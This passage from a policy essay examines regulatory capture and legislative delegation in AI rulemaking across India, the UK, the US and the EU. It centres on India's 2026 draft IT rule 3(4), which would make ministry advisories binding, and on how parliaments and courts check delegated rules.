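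Regulated companies often help fund their regulators. Large online services pay fees for Ofcom's work under the Online Safety Act, and drug and device companies supply nearly half of the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies can't withhold these compulsory fees to punish a regulator, but they may gain influence when the fees come up for renewal. Congress reauthorises the FDA's drug fees every five years, after the agency negotiates performance goals, including review times, with the industry.

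Private auditors are more exposed to influence, and two of the AI bills in Congress would rely on them. Starting in 2009, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, where each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and these factories then polluted less. An AI law could adopt all three changes at little cost.

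### The prime minister's video

Carpenter and Moss allow for capture by interests other than industry, so their test can also be applied to a ruling party. India's IT ministry issued its March 2024 advisory after Google's Gemini gave an unwelcome answer about Narendra Modi. A fair ministry would treat equally unreliable chatbots alike, but Krutrim, an Indian chatbot that made up answers, drew much less attention from officials. Google had far more users than Krutrim, which is an innocent explanation for some of the difference, but not for why a minister singled out an answer about his own leader. The Internet Governance Project also observed that a permission rule for large platforms would let the government control how AI developed in India.

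In August 2026 the committee that had written India's 27th report on AI did the opposite of checking this kind of behaviour, contrary to what supporters of parliamentary committees might expect.

On 23 July Modi posted a video promising young people strict action over leaked exam papers. Facebook later blocked it for five or six hours. Users saw a notice that it was unavailable because of a legal request (Singh, 2026, *Meta ready to apologise for brief restriction of PM Modi’s Facebook post*). Meta blamed a technical error, and on 3 August it told the committee that it was ready to apologise.

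Two days later the committee's secretariat wrote to the IT ministry, as The Pioneer's *PM's video removed from FB* (2026) reports. The letter demanded an unqualified apology from Mark Zuckerberg within three days and said that Meta might otherwise lose its safe harbour. The chair, Nishikant Dubey, an MP from Modi's party, told reporters that there would be "a flood of FIRs" (the police reports that open criminal cases) and that those responsible would go to jail.

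The committee had some legitimate complaints. In the same letter, it asked for action against platforms that leave child sexual abuse material online, and Dubey asked what ordinary users could expect if Meta treated a prime minister's post this way. But the letter cited section 79(3) of the IT Act, under which a platform loses protection if it helps with an unlawful act or fails to remove unlawful material after notice. Removing a lawful video by mistake meets neither condition. The committee was much bolder when the injured party was the prime minister than it had been in its AI report, where it mostly asked ministries for updates.

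A committee can only recommend, so the decision belonged to the ministry, and officials met Meta's executives on the day of the letter. In Open Magazine's *Meta Under Fire* (2026), an unnamed source said that Zuckerberg had sent his apologies and that officials had told Meta it had no safe harbour because its algorithms choose who receives each post. The Act does set such a condition, but the same reasoning would apply to almost every large social network. Raising the issue in a meeting about the prime minister's video made a general legal question look like a penalty.

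Indian committees meet in private, so outsiders can't tell whether opposition members supported the ultimatum. Either they did, and the mixed membership that makes a committee's advice more believable didn't protect Meta, or they dissented and the letter didn't mention it.

### Industry input is also information

Companies have information that rule-makers need, so a rule-maker who refused to hear them would write worse rules. In the model from the earlier sections, the House gains something even from an expert who wants labels 0.2 stricter than it does, and also from a company that wants them 0.2 laxer.

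Companies have to spend money to gather information. In the formal model in *Regulatory capture and quality*, the chance to influence a regulator gives an industry a reason to produce more of it. A regulator that is completely immune to influence is therefore generally not the one that serves the public best.

The advice can lose its value once the House has another source. Suppose a research office has already told the House whether *ω*, the fact it doesn't know, lies in the upper or lower half of its range. A company's unsupported claim is then believable only if its preferred outcome is within 0.125 of the House's. At a distance of 0.2, the claim adds nothing. Evidence that the House can check, such as test results or internal documents, would still help. Rule-makers should therefore want companies' data much more than their opinions, and should worry most when companies offer only opinions.

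The evidence so far does not show which route is most exposed to lobbying. Congress looks exposed partly because American lobbyists have to report their spending every quarter. India has no lobbying register, so a ministry in Delhi could hear from just as many companies and leave almost no public record. Comparing published totals would therefore make the more open system look worse.

Researchers could collect a few hundred specific requests about AI rules that companies, campaign groups and politicians made to legislatures, ministries, regulators and standards committees. A panel that didn't know who had made each request would judge whether granting it would serve the public. Other researchers would then compare the first draft of each rule with the final text to see which requests succeeded. The route most exposed to harmful company influence would be the one where companies most often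 won requests that the panel thought harmful.

That method would miss favours granted before the first draft, so the researchers would also need officials' diaries, meeting notes and career histories, probably through freedom of information requests. Political capture needs a separate comparison. In India, where Modi's video was restored within six hours, they could measure how long wrongly removed posts by ministers, opposition leaders and ordinary users took to return, and whether any official intervened.

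## How much a legislature may delegate, and who checks the result

One reason to combine legislation with executive rulemaking is that a company or a ruling party gains less from influencing a minister whose powers are narrow. In a combined system, the legislature writes the main duties into a statute, limits what ministers or regulators may do under it, and sets a date when their powers expire. Ministers or regulators write the detail and keep it up to date.

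A labelling statute of this kind might require anyone who publishes realistic AI-made video of a person to disclose that it is AI-made, and let the minister decide the form of the label for three years. If someone invented a better watermark in March, the minister could require it by May. But the minister couldn't extend the duty to text, as the draft of India's synthetic media rules did, or use the same power to shorten the deadline for removing a political post, as the final rules did.

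### Fixed limits, adjustable detail

The best-known early statement of this position is British. In 1929 the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Hewart, published *The New Despotism*, which accused civil servants of using delegated powers to escape both Parliament and the courts. The government appointed a committee under Lord Donoughmore, which reported in 1932 that Parliament couldn't manage without delegation because it lacked the time and technical knowledge to settle every detail and couldn't foresee every problem. But the committee wanted each statute to state clearly the limits of any power it delegated, and each house to have a committee that examined such powers. It thought ministers should get power to amend Acts only in exceptional cases, and then only for a year.

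In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws on American administrative law to ask when people should let AI systems make governance decisions. Agencies know more than Congress but may have different goals, so Congress can delegate for specific purposes and require agencies to follow a procedure. A judge who can't tell whether a pollution limit is right can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons.

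The model from the earlier sections gives a rough idea of how much a limit helps. Suppose the strictness of a labelling rule runs from 0 to 1, and the rule the House would want if it knew all the facts is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. A minister who knows the facts but always wants a rule 0.2 stricter causes a loss of 0.04. If the House forbids any rule stricter than 0.8, the minister can still choose freely when the facts call for a lenient rule but is held to 0.8 when they call for a strict one. The expected loss falls to 0.2² − (4/3) × 0.2³, or about 0.029, which is the lowest any cap can achieve.

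The cap goes out of date, though. If the right rule becomes stricter by 0.1 a year and the House never moves the cap, the cap's advantage disappears after two years, when the right rule has shifted by exactly as much as the minister and the House disagree. After that, the House would do better with no cap. This is a good reason to put an expiry date on the limits as well as the powers, especially in legislatures that rarely revisit their statutes.

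Supporters of legislatures object that the details often determine the policy. A statute that regulates "high-risk" AI but lets a minister decide what is high-risk leaves most of the policy to the minister. British peers call such laws skeleton bills, and in its 2021 report *Democracy Denied?*, the House of Lords committee that examines delegated powers criticised governments for relying on them too much.

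Supporters of rulemaking by ministers object that legislators write the wrong things into law. India's Parliament defined "intermediary" in a 2000 statute, and the IT ministry, MeitY, now can't say clearly whether a chatbot is one. The EU's legislators kept control of the list of banned AI practices, so they had to pass a new law to add nudifier apps.

Each objection is valid for some statutes. Legislators should probably fix the things that don't depend on the current state of AI, such as who has a duty, whose rights a rule can restrict and how large a penalty can be. Numbers and techniques are safer in delegated rules. The EU made its computing threshold easy to change through delegated rules, but the European Commission still hasn't changed it.

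### Where courts draw the line

Indian courts let Parliament delegate a great deal, but not its "essential legislative function" of choosing a policy and giving some standard for applying it. The doctrine dates from a 1951 Supreme Court opinion. The Court applied it in *Hamdard Dawakhana* to a 1954 statute that banned advertisements for remedies for certain conditions and let the government add any other disease to the list. In 1959 it struck out the power to add diseases as "uncanalised", because Parliament had given no guidance on which ones to choose.

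Parliament restored the power in 1963 but set a standard for its use. The government could add only conditions that need a doctor's timely attention or have no accepted remedy, and it had to consult an expert board first. This clause is close to a model for AI. Indian judges seldom strike down a statute for excessive delegation. They more often find that a ministry's rule exceeds its parent Act, as the Bombay High Court did with the rule on the government's fact-check unit.

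The American test is also lenient. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but it has struck down statutes for lacking one only in 1935. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission charge telecom companies whatever is "sufficient" to subsidise phone and internet service. Six of the nine justices thought "sufficient" set a maximum as well as a minimum.

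The major questions doctrine is stricter, but it concerns how clearly Congress granted a power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't use an old clause of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity supply away from coal, because a decision that important needed clear authorisation from Congress. An agency that tried to license frontier AI models under a decades-old statute would probably lose for the same reason. The Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models raises a similar question, although judges usually defer more to the executive on national security. The AI bills in Congress would avoid the problem by granting the powers explicitly.

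EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a subject for legislation. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders, which the Council had adopted under a power to fill in details of the border code. The rules covered when guards could stop and search a boat and where they should take people they rescued. The Court held that these were political choices affecting fundamental rights, so they belonged in a law that Parliament had helped to make. It left the rules in force until legislators replaced them two years later. By this reasoning the Commission probably couldn't use a delegated act to ban a new use of AI, even if the AI Act purported to allow it.

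Britain has no such limit, because its courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. Parliament can even let ministers amend Acts by regulation, using what lawyers call Henry VIII powers. Judges read these powers narrowly. In 2016 the Supreme Court rejected a minister's plan to deny civil legal aid to most people who hadn't lived lawfully in Britain for a year. It held that his power to remove kinds of case from the scheme didn't let him exclude groups of people.

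AI makes Henry VIII powers attractive to governments. In February 2026 British ministers sought powers to act on chatbots and children's use of social media within months of a consultation, without waiting for a new Act each time the technology changed. That is a reasonable argument for such powers, but it would justify them for almost any AI rule.

### How often parliaments stop a rule

Because courts allow most delegation, the main check has to come from the legislature that granted the power. Each of the four systems gives legislators a way to stop a rule.

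| Check | Votes needed | Rules stopped | Use on digital rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: laying before Parliament | Both houses | None under the IT Act | Motion against platform rules failed in 2012 |
| UK: negative and affirmative procedures | Either house | 17 of about 170,000 from 1950 to the mid-2010s | Online safety thresholds passed in 2025 despite criticism |
| US: Congressional Review Act | Both houses, plus the president or a veto override | 20 by the end of 2024, at least 16 more in 2025 | Broadband privacy rules in 2017, payment app rules in 2025 |
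| EU: objection to delegated acts | Most MEPs or a qualified majority of governments | Probably fewer than 20 of more than 1,000 | Connected car rules in 2019 |

None of these checks is known to have stopped a rule written specifically for AI.

In 2012 P. Rajeeve, a Communist member of India's Rajya Sabha, moved to annul the IT ministry's 2011 rules for platforms, the first version of the rules that now cover deepfakes. Members of other parties also criticised the rules, but the house rejected the motion after the minister, Kapil Sibal, promised to consult MPs. In 2013 the Lok Sabha's Committee on Subordinate Legislation asked the ministry to clear up ambiguous terms. The rules stayed much the same until 2015, when the Supreme Court narrowed one of them in *Shreya Singhal*, holding that a platform has to remove a post only after a court order or a government notification.

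The two committees on subordinate legislation, one in each house, can only recommend changes, and they examine few rules. PRS Legislative Research estimated in 2012 that the Lok Sabha committee had examined fewer than one in 50 of the rules laid before Parliament in the previous few years. Ministers also risk little by laying a rule late. In *Atlas Cycle* (1979) the Supreme Court held, under a different statute, that failing to lay an order didn't invalidate it.

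India's IT ministry (MeitY) made the current IT Rules in February 2021 and had amended them four times by March 2026. Courts suspended or struck down parts of the original rules (the ethics code for online news) and of a 2023 amendment (the fact-check unit). Parliament has not annulled any of the rules or amendments, so in practice litigation has been the check on ministers in this field.

British scrutiny is more systematic. A joint committee of both houses checks nearly every instrument for legal defects, and a Lords committee flags instruments that raise policy concerns. Votes are rare because members must accept or reject an instrument whole. In February 2025 peers criticised regulations under the Online Safety Act that reserved the heaviest duties for large platforms and so left out small sites that promote suicide. Rejecting them would have left the large platforms without those duties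 as well. The regulations took effect that month.

The Lords committee that examines delegated powers may do more good because it acts earlier. It reports on the powers in each government bill while peers can still amend them, and ministers often accept its advice. Its job is to examine clauses like the new power to inspect foreign AI companies, which ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October.

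American figures for overturned rules look the most impressive, but they reflect changes of government more than legislative scrutiny. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets the Senate pass a resolution against a recent rule by simple majority, and an agency can't reissue a rejected rule in substantially the same form. But presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own agencies' rules, so nearly all the successful ones came soon after the White House changed parties, and they mostly removed the previous administration's rules. In 2018 the Senate voted to reverse the repeal of net neutrality, a decision made under the sitting president, but the House never took it up.

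The American law covers guidance as well as formal rules, a feature India could use. In 2018 Congress overturned a bulletin on car loans that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued five years earlier without submitting it to Congress. The Government Accountability Office had found that the bulletin counted as a rule.

The EU's right of objection has worked at least once on a technical question. In 2019 the Commission adopted a delegated act on communication between cars that favoured a Wi-Fi standard over mobile networks. Parliament let it through, but the Council, where several governments wanted to keep 5G as an option, blocked it that July. Neither institution blocked the acts on platform audits and researchers' access to platform data under the Digital Services Act.

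### India's draft of 30 March 2026

All these checks assume that a binding rule takes a form legislators can recognise. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) proposes a change that would make this largely untrue. It appeared on 30 March 2026, the day Parliament's IT committee presented its report on AI. The new rule 3(4) would oblige platforms to follow the ministry's instructions about their duties under the main part of the IT Rules, whether issued as an order, advisory, guideline or code of practice. Compliance would become part of the "due diligence" platforms owe in return for safe harbour.

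The draft contains four safeguards. Each instrument would have to:

- be in writing
- name the legal provision behind it
- state whom it covers and what they must do
- be consistent with the IT Act and the Rules

Other clauses would let a committee of officials take up "matters" that a ministry refers to it, even if no one has complained, and would extend the committee's reach to news that ordinary users post.

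The ministry called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural". It said they would improve legal certainty, make its directions easier to enforce, and ensure effective oversight of what platforms host, particularly news. It has a point about certainty. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that platforms could previously contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a clearly defined consequence. In practice, they had to guess how the ministry would react. A binding instrument is also easier to challenge in court, because the government couldn't argue that it had no legal force. And the four safeguards are more than any advisory has to meet today.

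The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, asked MeitY to withdraw the draft. In a statement printed in full in NewsClick's *MeitY Draft Rules an SOS for Digital Rights* (2026), the group argues that the rule gives the ministry "uncanalised power", the defect that the Supreme Court found in *Hamdard Dawakhana*. It also argues that *Shreya Singhal* requires a court order or a government notification before a platform must act, and that an advisory is neither. Platforms facing a constant threat to their immunity would remove too much content. The group wants the government to go to Parliament instead.

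Its most practical objection is that the draft doesn't require MeitY to publish the instruments. The group's blog post, republished by The Wire as *Neither 'Clarificatory' Nor 'Procedural'* (2026), gives the ministry's January letter to X about Grok as an example of private correspondence. A requirement to name a legal basis is less useful if only the recipient can read it. SFLC.in (2026), the digital rights group that analysed removals after this year's protests, points to a telecom ministry order requiring phone makers to install a government security app. The public learned of the order from journalists, and the government dropped it within days, so publicity evidently mattered.

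In May the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, asked the government to withdraw or substantially revise the draft. Its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) objects that the rule "collapses the distinction between a lawful order and an administrative preference". Some of its members would have to obey the letters, so it isn't neutral, but groups with nothing to gain commercially make the same main objection. It also asked for a more open consultation. MeitY had promised never to disclose the comments it received, which encourages candour but prevents others from checking whose advice it took.

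### Is the draft within the ministry's power?

In *CCG NLUD's Written Submission*, from a research centre at National Law University Delhi, Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that draft rule 3(4) exceeds the IT Act in two ways. Section 87 lets the government write rules about the steps a platform must take, but the draft would declare in advance that whatever the ministry later asks for is one of those steps. Section 87(3) also requires the government to lay every rule before Parliament, and the ministry's letters would have the effect of rules without being laid before it.

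The argument about the scope of the power looks stronger than the one about laying. *Atlas Cycle* weakens the laying argument, and the government would presumably lay rule 3(4) itself before Parliament, so MPs would have one chance to object. On scope, MeitY could cite section 79, which already makes safe harbour depend on following guidelines that the government may "prescribe", although the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. A court would have to decide whether a rule requiring intermediaries to obey the ministry's letters prescribes what those letters contain. If it does, the ministry could replace most of the IT Rules with letters.

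The government seems to accept that some changes to safe harbour need Parliament. *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that officials were considering in November whether to end blanket protection for platforms whose algorithms rank or promote posts, and that they said this would require amending the IT Act. Removing a platform's protection because it ignored a letter is different, since the Act already makes protection conditional on due diligence. But the platform would face the same liability, and Parliament would have had no say on the letter.

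### Testing the four safeguards

SFLC.in's *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* (2026) notes that an advisory like the one MeitY issued on AI on 1 March 2024 could become binding under the new rule. That advisory was in writing, but it didn't make clear whom it covered. It would probably also have failed the draft's requirement of consistency with the Act and the Rules, neither of which mentions government permission for AI models. A court could therefore have struck it down under the draft, but only after somebody sued, and a company that ignored the advisory while waiting for judgment would have risked its immunity.

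The October 2026 advisory, issued during the protests, is a harder case. According to Hindustan Times, it asked platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context. The IT Rules already require platforms to make reasonable efforts against misinformation, so MeitY could probably have written this advisory to satisfy all four safeguards. The worst abuse of binding advisories might therefore be issuing a well-drafted one with an ordinary request at a politically convenient time.

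MeitY can already notify a binding rule in a day, so the need for speed can't justify the change. Rule 3(4) would mainly let the ministry skip publication in the gazette and scrutiny by Parliament, neither of which delays a rule for long.

MeitY showed in April that it can use the ordinary route even for small changes. On 21 April it added a clause to the same draft that would require labels on AI-made video to stay visible throughout, and it extended the comment deadline from 14 April to 7 May. Mishra, Narain and Chowdhury (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Information Technology*, pointed out that a permanent label could cover much of a vertical phone video, and that the new label duty, unlike the duty to embed metadata, has no exception for when it isn't technically feasible. Under rule 3(4), MeitY could have issued the change as a guideline on how to "operationalise" the existing label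 duty, and nobody would have had a right to see it beforehand.

Mishra and colleagues think any such power would need, at minimum, an Act of Parliament, publication of every instrument and review by a judge before platforms must comply. Publishing takes the ministry almost no effort. Prior review by a judge would be too slow for a faked nude picture, so an expiry date would be a better safeguard in such cases. Parliament could let a published advisory bind platforms for, say, 60 days, after which it would lapse unless MeitY had turned it into a rule and laid it before both houses. The draft has no expiry date, and it lacks the monthly review and minimum rank for officers that MeitY adopted for takedown notices in October 2025 (Nishith Desai Associates, 2025).

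As of early December 2026, MeitY had not notified rule 3(4). In August an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might notify it separately from the rest of the draft. Meanwhile, MeitY has continued to rely on non-binding advisories. Campaigners would like its December advisory on telling users about takedown notices to be enforced, which makes the draft harder to dismiss. The simplest way to enforce it would be to put that one duty into the Rules.

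### A record that would show control

Counts of rejected rules are a poor measure of control, because they miss the drafts that ministers withdraw before they can be rejected and include reversals that happen only because of an election. Tracking each rule from draft to expiry would be a better measure.

In India, the first step would be a public register of every instrument that can cause a platform to lose its immunity, whatever the ministry calls it. Each entry would give the legal basis, the date, the expiry date and the number of posts or products affected. The ministry would publish the comments it received, removing names where the writer had a good reason, and explain what it changed. Parliament's committees would record whether they had read the rule, how long it had been in force when they did, and how the ministry answered them.

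Committees can't read every rule, and at present they choose which ones to examine, so even when they find no faults they learn little about the rest. They should choose part of their sample at random. If they examined 50 randomly chosen rules and found none that exceeded its statute, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all rules did. If they found several bad rules and the ministry corrected them within weeks, delegation would be under reasonable control even if no house ever voted to annul anything. It would not be under control if the ministry mostly ignored the findings, or if the courts kept discovering faults that the committees had missed.

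The register should also list unused powers. Delegation also fails when ministers or regulators let a rule go out of date without using their power to update it, and an annulment vote cannot fix that. Legislators could, for example, require the Commission to publish its reasons each year for leaving the AI Act's computing threshold unchanged. MEPs could then question officials about those reasons, even in a year with no delegated act to object to.
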